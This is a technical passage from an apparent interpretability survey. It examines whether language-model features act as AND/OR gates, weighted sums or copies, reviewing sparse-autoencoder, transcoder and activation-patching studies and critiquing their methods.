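These networks therefore learned ANDs with shared neurons, but didn't compute more clauses than they had neurons. Adler and colleagues note that a network can compute many more clauses when each has two inputs, because the clauses' codes can overlap more. They also say that most of their evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer, and they only speculate that soft boolean formulas are central to larger networks. Since the training tasks were themselves boolean formulas, one would expect a boolean solution.

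In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network on the all-pairs task, with too few hidden neurons to use one for each pair. The network learned the task. According to *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas's earlier post on the experiment, every neuron was useful for computing every output. The network didn't use small random subsets, and in that respect it was more like the random layer, where each neuron reads every input. Newgas thinks that the exact distribution of the weights matters little, but that weights of equal size may be slightly more efficient, since a neuron with a near-zero weight for an input contributes almost nothing to that input's ANDs.

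If language models compute gates in this dense way, the Estonia AND would be spread over the whole block, so looking for one neuron that implements it would be pointless. A small network can seem to compute in superposition when it doesn't. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examined a different toy model, which appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. The model's advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training labels, and disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

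### Why probes find XORs of unrelated features

In January 2024, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reported experiments with probes, which are linear classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. The probes could find XORs of apparently unrelated features, such as "has_true" and "has_banana", even though the model had no obvious reason to compute them. If the model represents two features linearly, a probe for their AND or OR may work without any gate in the model, since a weighted sum with a cut-off is enough. A probe for their XOR works only if some nonlinear step has already happened inside the model.

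One possible reason is that models compute many combinations early because some may prove useful later. The post's author found that idea interesting but had trouble seeing what use most of these XORs could have. Another possibility is that the XORs are side effects. One commenter on the post suggested that a model represents A slightly differently when B is present, for instance because the two features share neurons or compete for the same attention heads. If the difference is systematic, a probe can use it to detect the XOR. The XOR signal should then be weak compared with the signals for A and B, which would also explain why ordinary probes usually learn the intended feature.

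The formulas at the start of this section suggest a similar explanation. Newgas argues that the circuitry for one boolean operation makes all the others readable, so a model that computes ANDs gets XORs as a by-product. Even Hänni and colleagues' random layer, which has not learned any operation, provides readable ANDs and therefore XORs.

The XOR results therefore show that language models contain nonlinear combinations of features, but not whether the models use them. The same doubt applies to AND and OR. The constructions prove that a layer can compute many gates efficiently, and small networks learn gates when their task requires them, but GPT-2's task is to predict the next word, which may not require them. A direction for "Baltic place AND place name" in GPT-2's activations could help it predict text about Estonia, or it could be a by-product that no later layer uses.

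## Copies, sums and gates in trained models

A layer can compute gates, but that doesn't mean later features usually come from them. A later feature may also be a copy of an earlier one or a weighted sum of several. Researchers have found evidence for all three relations in trained models, though most of their methods can't distinguish a gate from a sum.

### Copies

Comparing feature directions is the way to look for copies that takes the least compute. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), by Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, uses only the decoder directions of the SAEs, so its method doesn't require running any text through the model. It compares features in the residual stream and in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. The matches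 form a "flow graph" that follows a feature from layer to layer. The model probably carried a feature forward if its best match is in the earlier residual stream, and the MLP block probably wrote it if the only close match is in the MLP output.

Laptev and colleagues also used the graphs to steer the topic of generated text by amplifying or suppressing matched features in several layers at once. This is evidence that the matched features affect the text, but it doesn't show whether the model copied them or computed them afresh.

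The number of features that count as copies depends on the similarity threshold. Cho and colleagues use a cosine threshold of 0.3 and find that most layer 1 features in GPT-2 small have a counterpart in layer 2, but two directions that just meet this threshold are 73 degrees apart. Balcells and colleagues use a much stricter correlation threshold and find that more than half of the features at each layer appear or disappear.

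The features without a close match can't be copies, but they could be sums or gates. An equal blend of ten earlier directions at right angles to each other has a similarity of only 0.32 to each of them. A gate can write its output in a direction unrelated to either input, which gives a similarity near zero.

Droste and colleagues studied triples of an earlier stream feature, an MLP-output feature and a later stream feature. In 62.1% of the strong-effect triples in Pythia-160M and 18.9% of those in Gemma-3-4B, neither input's direction matched the later feature's, even when a similarity of 0.4 counted as a match. High similarity was still good evidence that the MLP block wrote the later feature directly. In the Pythia triples where the MLP-output feature and the later feature had a similarity of at least 0.7, removing the first had a strong effect on the second 70.2% of the time, compared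 with 14.5% for all triples. In these cases the later feature is essentially a copy of something the MLP block has just written, and the similarity doesn't show how the block computed it.

### Sums

In December 2023, a small group of interpretability researchers looked at exactly that step. They trained SAEs on the residual stream before each MLP block of Pythia-70M and on the block's output, then tried to predict the output features from the input features. If $x$ is the list of input feature values and $y$ the predicted list of output values, their four candidate formulas were

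$$y = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad y = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)).$$

The first formula makes every output feature a weighted sum of input features. The last two have a hidden layer of thresholds, so they can represent gates. In all five layers the researchers tested, the final ReLU made little difference to the error, whether or not the formula had a hidden layer. They then compared the first formula with the third.

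The formula with a hidden layer was better on average, by a wide margin in layers 2 and 5, but a few features accounted for much of the gap. The table shows the share of output features for which the linear formula's squared error was less than 0.001 above the other formula's, and the two largest differences in each layer, after rescaling to make layers comparable.

| Layer | Features with a difference below 0.001 | Largest difference | Second largest |
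|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 0.140 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.337 | 0.332 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.046 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.053 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 1.556 | 0.012 |

Many of the extreme cases were features that fire very strongly on the first few tokens of a text and on its first full stop or line break. These features are a known oddity of language models and don't look like combinations of concepts.

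The researchers then added a penalty on the weights, so that each output feature would depend on only a few inputs. One output feature in layer 1 came out as

$$0.26\,f_{\text{former}} + 0.23\,f_{\text{old}} + 0.10\,f_{\text{young}},$$

where the three inputs respond to the words "former", "old" and "young". The output was about half as strong on "young" as on the other two words, as the weights suggest. The researchers described this as a weighted OR. But a token can't be "old" and "young" at once, so if each input responds only to its own word, this OR is just a sum and doesn't need a gate.

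Their second example was an output feature for "said" and similar words with no quotation before them:

$$0.68\,f_{\text{said}} - 0.21\,f_{\text{said after a quotation}}.$$

The weights alone don't support the researchers' reading of this feature as "A AND NOT B". If both inputs are 1, the output is 0.47, so B reduces the output without switching it off. B has to be more than three times as strong as A to bring the output to zero. On one token the researchers examined, B was about 5.1, enough to cancel an A of up to 1.6. Whether the feature behaves like a gate therefore depends on how strong the two inputs usually are.

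A reader asked for details missing from the write-up, including how many features were active on an average token, since a dictionary with too many active features would make the result less interesting. The reader also asked how well Pythia still predicted the next token when the linear formula replaced the MLP, whether the errors were measured on text held out of training, and exactly how the researchers had defined the loss difference for a feature.

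The last question matters a great deal for rare features. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 10,000, always with the value 2. A linear formula that predicts zero on every token has an average squared error of 4/10,000, or 0.0004. Even a perfect rival formula would reduce the error by less than 0.001, so the feature would count as linear even though the linear formula never predicts that it fires. If the researchers averaged over all tokens, the high percentages could partly reflect how rarely features fire.

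They also repeated the fit for attention blocks. Surprisingly, many attention-output features were predictable from input features at the same position, even though attention brings in information from other positions. A good linear fit can therefore come from features that merely occur together. The researchers described the project as quick work with many arbitrary choices, including the 0.001 cutoff. Their results make sums a serious alternative to gates, but the percentages shouldn't be taken as a measurement of how many features are linear.

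### Features that merge their parents

The same idea has since returned in a more developed form. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, fitted sparse linear maps between the SAE features of successive layers of GPT-2 small. If $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ hold the feature values of an earlier and a later layer over many inputs, their method looks for the matrix of weights $A$ that minimises

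$$\lVert Z_j - A^{\top} Z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1.$$

The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. The inputs were 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from linguistics publications.

Yin's team then started from a few features in layer 12 and followed the weights backwards. A concept for words ending in "-self" persisted from layer 8 to layer 12. One layer 9 feature merged the concepts of two layer 8 features. A layer 11 feature kept only "himself" from a layer 10 feature for "-self" words. The team chose these paths to illustrate what the method can find, so the examples don't show how common each pattern is.

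Merging is the pattern that most resembles a gate, but the method can't tell whether it is one. Take an AND of two inputs, with all four rows of the truth table equally common, and ignore the penalty. The best linear fit without a constant gives each input a weight of one third:

| A | B | A AND B | Linear fit, A/3 + B/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
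| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

A feature that was the sum A/3 + B/3 would get the same two weights as an AND. An OR would get a weight of two thirds for each input, as would the sum 2A/3 + 2B/3. A gate and a sum differ in the errors of the fit, which Yin and colleagues treat as a consequence of using a linear approximation. They present the method as a way to find which components depend on which, and warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects.

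Linear regression seems able to find many connections without modelling how they combine. On 17 tasks with known circuits, the linear version differed from the true circuit by 3.16 connections on average, compared with 2.98 for a leading method based on interventions. A nonlinear version lowered the average only to 2.84 and took 3.7 times as long. However, these tests used components such as attention heads, and the results for SAE features include some false links. One path connects "hunger/thirst" to "-self", which the researchers attribute to the two concepts occurring in the same sentences.

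### Transcoders as a more direct tool

An SAE describes a layer's activations but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder has a similar structure but a different task: it reads the MLP block's input and tries to reproduce its output. In the notation used earlier for SAEs,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh' + b), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h') \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

Each transcoder feature is a thresholded sum of the block's input. If an upstream feature writes in direction $d$ and a transcoder feature has encoder row $w$, the weight connecting them through the residual stream is the dot product $w \cdot d$, which is the same for every text. Researchers can therefore read the weights and the threshold directly, much as they can for the neurons of a vision network.

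Reading the weights still isn't enough to identify a gate. The group that studied Pythia-70M gave the example

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2.1\,f_1 + 1.5\,f_2 - 4).$$

If both inputs are usually about 1.5 when they fire, neither can switch the unit on alone, but together they produce an output of 1.4, so the unit acts as an AND. If they usually reach 3, either is enough and the unit acts as an OR. The same weights can therefore implement either function, depending on how strongly the text activates the inputs.

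Large transcoders also have many connections that never matter, because when millions of features share one residual stream, two features can have a sizeable connecting weight even if they never fire together. Researchers at Anthropic filter these connections by taking into account how often and how strongly the features are active together. This makes the remaining connections easier to interpret, but the analysis then depends on co-activation statistics again. The filter also tends to remove the NOT inputs of a gate, since a feature that reliably keeps another one off is rarely active at the same time.

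The Anthropic team uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This design shows how much of an ordinary computation can consist of copies. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1. The shorter version is easier to read but may hide real computation, since Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to reinforce each other along the original chain and the shorter version doesn't show this.

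### How a model adds 6 and 9

The clearest example of a gate comes from arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how much each contributes to later ones. The graph also includes error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and it takes the model's attention patterns as given.

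For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains two main pathways, one for approximate size and one for final digits. In the first, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that pair, usually written "_6 + _9", which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, a sum near 92 and a final digit of 5 give 95.

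Arithmetic explains why the pair feature is needed. Suppose a single transcoder feature tried to detect every sum ending in 5, by adding one contribution for the left digit and one for the right and applying a threshold. Write $T(6,9)$ for its total on 6 + 9. Because the contributions simply add,

$$T(6,9) + T(7,8) = T(6,8) + T(7,9).$$

Suppose a transcoder feature should fire when two digits have a sum ending in 5, and it fires whenever the separate contributions from the two digits add up to a positive total. It should fire on 6 + 9 and on 7 + 8, so both of those totals must be positive. The pairs 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 use the same four contributions, so at least one of their totals is positive too, and the feature wrongly fires on a sum ending in 4 or 6. A transcoder therefore needs an intermediate step with features for particular pairs, like the entries of an addition table. This argument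 applies to the transcoder's features. The model's own neurons can compute the result in other ways if they multiply two readings of their input.

To see what the pair feature responds to, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums are a much better test than ordinary text because they include many examples of every row of the truth table. The two final digits are 6 and 9, in either order, in 200 of the sums. Another 3,400 contain only one of these digits in a final position, and 6,400 contain neither. If the feature were an OR or a plain sum of the two digit features, it would also respond on many of the 3,400. Plotted on a grid, a feature that responds only to the pair appears as isolated points, while a feature for a single digit appears as stripes. The researchers named the features from such plots.

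Lindsey's team report that the feature responds to both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6. By the same arithmetic as above, a single threshold that passes both must also pass 6 + 6 or 9 + 9, unless an earlier nonlinear step has combined the digits. The AND may therefore have an exception or take more than one step.

The Anthropic team also suppressed the features for a final 6. This weakened the pair feature and everything after it on the digit pathway but left the pathway for approximate size mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Suppressing the features for a final 9 also shut down the digit pathway, and the answer became 91. Both digit features are therefore causes of the pair feature.

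This result fits an AND, where losing either input turns off the output, but it also fits a sum or an OR, because the researchers suppressed a feature by setting it to the negative of its original value instead of to zero. In the table, both inputs start at 1, and the OR is computed as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$.

| Function | Both inputs at 1 | One input set to 0 | One input set to −1 |
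|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Setting an input to zero gives different results for the three functions, relative to their starting values. Reversing the input turns all three off. The evidence for an AND therefore comes from the grid of 10,000 sums, while the interventions show that the digit features drive the result.

The pair feature also works outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model has to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with the "_9 + _9" feature, the predicted year changed to 1998, which has the same final digit as 9 + 9. This confirms that later steps use the pair feature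 to choose the final digit, but it doesn't test how the model computes the feature from its inputs.

Changes in the model's answer are the most reliable part of this evidence. The interventions hold the activations of some layers at their altered values, so certain effects on other features within those layers are guaranteed to match the graph. Lindsey's team acknowledge this and give the most weight to the model's outputs. They also say that they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are selected successes. The addition feature shows that a trained model can contain a gate with a clear purpose, but it is weak evidence about how many other features are gates, especially since one would expect to find gates in addition.

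### Written rules for attention features

*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) is the most literal attempt to describe features as logical formulas. Friedman and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small. As inputs, they used features from the same residual-stream SAEs as the GPT-2 study.

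A head decides how much to attend from the current position $t$ to an earlier position $i$ by computing

$$a_{t,i} \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{j,k} f_j(x_t)\,f_k(x_i)\,s_{jk}\Big).$$

Here $f_j(x_t)$ is the value of feature $j$ at the current position, $f_k(x_i)$ is the value of feature $k$ at the earlier position, and $s_{jk}$ is a fixed weight. Because the two values are multiplied, a pair of features affects the sum only if both are on. The head then copies information from each position in proportion to the attention that position gets.

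One feature in the first layer fires on "then" when "If" occurred earlier in the text. Rules like this, called "skip-gram" rules, are ANDs of two features at different positions. A feature may have many rules, and Friedman and colleagues predict that it will fire if any of them holds, so the full description is an OR of ANDs. Most features needed around 100 rules to be described well, and features in later layers were harder to describe.

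Some features also depend on the absence of certain words. One fires on "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but much less if the text contains "twitter". That word acts as a distractor, weakening the feature by drawing attention away from "://". A list of the feature's strongest activations wouldn't reveal this effect. The paper gives the share of features with such a distractor as over a quarter, over a third or a majority in different passages.

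To test these rules, the researchers took texts that activated a first-layer feature and put one to four copies of the distracting word in front. The more copies they added, the further the feature's activation fell. This is closer to a competition for attention, in which each copy takes a share, than to a strict NOT, which would switch the feature off at the first copy. They also found a few features that depend on counts, such as one that tends to respond more strongly when "games" has occurred several times.

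Friedman's team scored the skip-gram rules by precision and recall, which correspond to measures used for single features in the GPT-2 study. If $n_R$ is the number of tokens where the rule says "on", $n_D$ the number where the feature is actually on, and $n_{RD}$ the number where both are true, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{n_{RD}}{n_R}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{n_{RD}}{n_D}.$$

Precision measures how sufficient the whole rule is, and recall measures how necessary it is. A rule made of one AND needs high precision and high recall, but the search for AND pairs in GPT-2 checked only necessity.

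However, the researchers computed the scores on an artificially balanced sample. For each feature they took the 100 texts with the highest activations and 100 random texts with an activation of zero, and used half for choosing rules and half for scoring. In ordinary text, a feature is inactive on nearly all tokens. Suppose a rule fires on 90% of the active cases and 5% of the inactive ones. In a balanced sample its precision is 0.90/0.95, or 95%. If the feature is active on one token in a thousand, the rule's precision in ordinary text is under 2%, because inactive tokens outnumber active ones 999 to 1. Recall is probably too high as well, since the sample leaves out weak activations.

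The experiment also doesn't distinguish a gate from a sum, because it reduces the output to on or off. For a rule about uncommon words, a random text usually contains neither word, so it doesn't test the case where only one is present. The multiplication inside the attention formula is a good reason to expect AND-like behaviour, but the scores don't measure it.

### Countries and capitals

A gate could also join whole groups of features. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for such groups in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital city of China is", kept the most active features at each layer, and linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations over the prompt correlated above 0.9. They then removed features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary tokens and treated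 each connected group as a component. The high correlation threshold means that a component consists largely of features that rise and fall together, as copies would, so any gate would have to be between components.

Prompts about China's capital produced one component for China and another for capital cities. Setting one component's features to zero and amplifying another's could change the answer. Replacing the China component with one for Nigeria gave "Abuja", replacing the capital component with one for language gave "Chinese", and replacing both gave "English". The table shows how often such changes produced the intended answer, averaged over the relations in each task.

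| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries are strong, and the researchers got them with a prompt worded differently from the one that supplied the components. The method worked much less well for verbs. When the researchers changed only the relation, the model never switched to giving a synonym, an antonym or the past tense.

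A model can get "Beijing" by adding separate contributions from "China" and "capital", without computing "China AND capital". Suppose the capital component adds 3 points to the score of every capital city, and the China component adds 3 to every word connected with China. "Beijing" gets 6, while "Abuja" and "Shanghai" get 3 each. If Nigeria replaces China, "Abuja" gets 6 and "Beijing" falls to 3. The word that fits both components always wins, although the components never interact. The only nonlinear step is choosing the highest score at the end.

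One ablation experiment looks more like this sum than a strict AND. Before any change, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After Deng and colleagues removed the capital component, "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai" each had a probability between 5% and 7%. When they removed the China component instead, the top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. Each time, the remaining component still promoted all the words connected with it. That doesn't rule out a gate elsewhere in the model, since "Beijing" could get an extra boost when both components are active. But the success rates depend only on which answer comes first, and a sum without that boost could produce the same rates.

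## Testing a gate by switching features off and on

Deng and colleagues changed one component, then the other, then both, which is close to the right design for telling a gate from a sum. This design reveals much more if one measures how strongly a downstream feature fires each time, and not just which answer the model ranks first.

### Four conditions

The test runs the next layer four times on tokens where the upstream features A and B are both active: with both features in place, with only A, with only B, and with neither. Subtracting A's direction, multiplied by A's activation value, from the residual stream switches A off and leaves everything else in the stream unchanged, including whatever the SAE did not reconstruct. The second SAE then gives the value of the downstream feature D for each run. The table shows invented results for five ways in which D might depend on A and B.

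| Features left on | AND | OR | Sum | Copy of A | No link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only A | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Only B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

"No link" covers the case where the word "Estonia" activates all three features by separate routes.

An experiment that removes one feature at a time fills in only the first three rows, where an OR gives the same results as no link. The GPT-2 study's single ablations therefore couldn't distinguish the two. Removing both features together fills in the fourth row, which does distinguish them and takes only one more run. Doing all four runs for each of 7.4 trillion possible gates is infeasible, but it is practical for a short list of candidates.

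Averages can hide what happens on individual tokens. Suppose D needs both inputs on half the tokens, while either input is enough on the other half. "Only A" then gives 0 on half the tokens and 10 on the rest. The average is 5, as for a sum, although D doesn't behave like a sum on any token, so it's better to look at the spread of values in each condition.

Feature directions also overlap. If the directions of A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and A has the value 10, subtracting A reduces the stream's component along B's direction by 5. B is then weaker than it should be in the "only B" condition. Running the edited stream through the upstream SAE again would catch this, since A should be off and B should be unchanged.

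Attention further complicates the test because it can bring in a feature from an earlier token. To test whether a feature for evidence in court is "evidence" AND "legal setting", one would have to remove the legal feature at every earlier position where it is active. The test also does not show whether the layer or the second SAE supplied a threshold.

### Noising and denoising

Activation patching is another way to switch features off and on. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two versions, noising and denoising. Both use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but inserts some activations from the corrupted one, to see which ones break the behaviour. Denoising runs it on the corrupted prompt and inserts clean activations,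 to see which ones restore the behaviour.

If A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted one, noising a single input moves from the first row of the table to the second or third. Denoising a single input reaches the same two rows from the fourth. The change in D is then:

| Intervention on one input | AND | OR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising (both on → one on) | −10 | 0 | −5 |
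| Denoising (both off → one on) | 0 | +10 | +5 |

Noising one input at a time reveals the inputs of an AND because corrupting either one turns the output off. Denoising one at a time misses them because restoring A leaves B corrupted, so the output stays off. For an OR, denoising reveals the inputs because restoring either one turns the output on, while noising misses them because the other input keeps it on. Either intervention changes the output of a sum.

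Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because neither word is enough alone. Inserting the neuron's clean activation restores "Prize" because that activation already contains the result of combining the two words. Likewise, restoring D itself would not show which features D depends on.

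The corrupted prompt has to change both inputs. Suppose the clean prompt mentions Estonia and the corrupted one mentions Latvia, and A is a feature for the Baltic region that is equally active on both. Noising A then replaces its value with an equal one, so nothing changes. If B is active only on "Estonia", noising B turns D off, so an AND of A and B would look like a copy of B. Heimersheim and Nanda note more generally that patching finds only the parts of a model that deal with the difference between the two prompts. They suggest using several corrupted versions, for example one that changes only "Nobel" and one that changes only "Peace".

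They generally prefer this method to setting activations to zero, partly because zero has no special meaning for most activations. This objection is weaker for SAE features, which are at zero on most tokens, but setting one to zero may still leave an unusual combination of features.

### Backups that activate after a removal

A redundant part of a model may be active alongside another part, or it may contribute almost nothing until that other part fails. The best-known example of the second kind in GPT-2 small involves the sentences about Mary and John at the store, where three attention heads, called name movers, help to write "Mary" to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the model normally scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for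 most of the loss. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of such backups as OR gates, but note that they usually compensate only partly. They cite earlier work in which the compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect. With a main input A and a backup B, the output might then be 10 with both on, 10 with only A, 7 with only B, and 0 with neither. Removing A alone lowers the output by 3 and removing B alone doesn't change it, so someone who tested the inputs separately would conclude that A matters a little and B not at all, even though removing both lowers the output by 10.

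A search based on co-activation would also miss such a backup, because the backup is inactive on the tokens where the main input is active. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed alone, so no score built from these quantities can distinguish them.

Their solution is to remove the known part, the name movers, first. They measure the effect of removing each other head with the name movers present and again with the name movers gone, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model (50% would be chance). When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%,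 so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage the removal does.

Gong and colleagues tested attention heads, but the same approach would help find the second input of a suspected OR among SAE features. If the first input, A, is already known, one would test each of the other 24,575 features with A present and with A removed. This would take about 49,000 runs, compared with 302 million to test every pair once.

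Two features in the same upstream layer can't back each other up in this way, because removing A from the finished stream doesn't change B's value there. But the attention and MLP blocks run after the removal, so removing A may change what the attention block adds, which may in turn change the MLP block's output. Gong and colleagues checked for compensation by holding the backup heads at their original outputs while removing the name movers, and the margin fell sharply. A gate test could do the same by holding the attention block's output fixed while removing A.

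### Sorting GPT-2's connections into gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the most systematic attempt to find gates by intervention. They treat the model as a network of attention heads and MLP blocks, with a connection wherever the output of one feeds into another. A circuit is the set of connections that matter for a task. To cut a connection, they replace its clean signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt, leaving the model's other connections alone.

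In their terms, several "senders" feed one "receiver". The senders form an AND gate if the receiver affects the output only when all of them are present, and an OR gate if any one of them is enough. They form an ADDER gate, the paper's name for a sum, if each contributes independently. Since noising finds ANDs and sums while denoising finds ORs and sums, Chen and colleagues run both searches and compare the results:

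| Noising finds the connection | Denoising finds it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | AND |
| no | yes | OR |
| yes | yes | ADDER |

They first checked the logic on a toy model with two heads that each output 1. Applying $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ to the heads' total output $x$ gives an AND, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ gives an OR, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ gives a sum. They then applied the method to GPT-2 small on three tasks. The first is the Mary and John task. In the second, the model must give a later year to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The third requires grammatical agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves".

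They used three existing methods to search for circuits. ACDC goes through the connections one by one and permanently cuts those that seem unimportant. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. EdgePruning learns which connections to keep. With noising, ACDC typically finds just one input of an OR gate. Cutting the first input has no effect, so ACDC discards it. The second input is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. The search order determines which input is kept. EAP estimates the effect of each connection with all the others intact, so it finds neither input.

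To test the labels, Chen and colleagues cut one or two connections into the same receiver, 30 times for each receiver, on the Mary and John task. They measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For AND gates, cutting two connections had about the same effect as cutting one. For OR gates, cutting one had little effect. For ADDER gates, cutting two had a much larger effect than cutting one. This is close to the four-condition test, but it measures the model's final output instead of the receiver.

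Removing a circuit found with both searches damaged GPT-2's performance more than removing one with the same number of connections found by noising alone. This is good evidence that noising misses connections the model can use as backups. Repeated runs of the combined search also gave more consistent circuits, which the paper attributes to finding complete OR gates. With EdgePruning there is a simpler explanation. The combined circuit comes from averaging two sets of learned values, which reduces random variation whether or not there are any gates.

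The labels make sense in terms of what the heads do. Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles of many heads in the Mary and John task in 2022, and Chen and colleagues compared those roles with the gates that ACDC found:

- AND gates mostly join different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues a repeated pattern, needs input both from a head that detects a repeated word and from one that tracks the previous word.
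- OR gates almost always join components with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head. These inputs look like backups for each other.
- ADDER gates often combine early and late layers and involve MLP blocks more. They also contribute most to the output, while ANDs and ORs contribute about equally.

The match with known roles is encouraging because the sorting rule used no information about those roles, but the evidence covers one task and one search method.

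### What the labels depend on

None of this tests the Estonia gate or similar gates between features. An attention head or MLP block handles many features at once, so an AND between two heads needn't involve an AND between any two SAE features. And a single MLP block could contain thousands of feature-level gates that this method would not detect.

Measuring the final output creates another problem. Chen and colleagues assume that the receiver connects directly to the output, because further gates in between would make the effects hard to interpret. Most components of GPT-2 have other components after them, so a receiver that only adds its inputs could look like an AND because of a threshold several layers later. KL divergence also isn't additive. For small changes it grows with the square of the shift in the model's scores, so two equal contributions to the same score have about four times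 the effect of one. Cutting one of two weak inputs to a sum can therefore have a small effect and cutting both a much larger one, as with an OR.

The rule can also mislabel gates. The paper says that ACDC and EdgePruning recover one input of an OR gate even with noising, while denoising recovers both, so one connection is in both circuits and is labelled ADDER. One input of an AND gate is mislabelled in the same way, because denoising recovers it too. A two-input gate then has only one correctly labelled connection. An XOR would also count as an ADDER, because switching either input changes the output from any starting point. The paper says that AND, OR and ADDER are enough to represent any circuit, but it has no category for XOR or for an input that switches a receiver off.

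A gate's label also depends on what is removed. Chen and colleagues find that the final output adds up the contributions of the three name movers, whereas Gong and colleagues find backups that take over from them. Both findings can be right, because cutting only the connection from a name mover to the output leaves the input to later heads unchanged, so the backups probably stay inactive. Removing the whole head changes that input.

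The proportions of the three gates are the least informative result. Chen and colleagues assume that the noising and denoising circuits should have the same number of connections. If each has 1,000 and they share 400, then 600 connections are labeled AND and 600 are labeled OR. The two counts match for any other overlap too, so if the circuits are exactly the same size, the ratio of AND to OR connections is always 1, regardless of what the model does.

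ACDC does give nearly equal numbers of AND and OR connections, with about as many ADDERs. EdgePruning gives far more ADDERs and low, similar numbers of ANDs and ORs. EAP gives noticeably fewer ORs than ANDs, which strict equality would rule out. But the published proportions are for a combined circuit, which selects connections by adding their effects in both directions, and the paper reports scaling the two searches only to a similar range, so the equality is not exact in practice. Still, the proportions change with the search method on the same model and tasks, so they can't be a fact about GPT-2.

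The paper justifies using noising and denoising circuits of equal size with a "misalignment score", which was acceptable when the researchers paired a noising circuit of 100 connections with a denoising circuit of about the same size. The score is based on how AND and OR gates should respond to one and two cuts. The later test with one and two cuts is less independent than it appears, because the researchers had already chosen sizes that made the labels fit those expected responses.

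Selection may also help explain why ADDER gates contribute most to the output. A connection with a strong effect is likely to pass both searches, which makes it an ADDER by definition, while a weaker one may only just pass one. The definition also allows an ADDER to have a single input, so an important connection with no partner counts as an ADDER.

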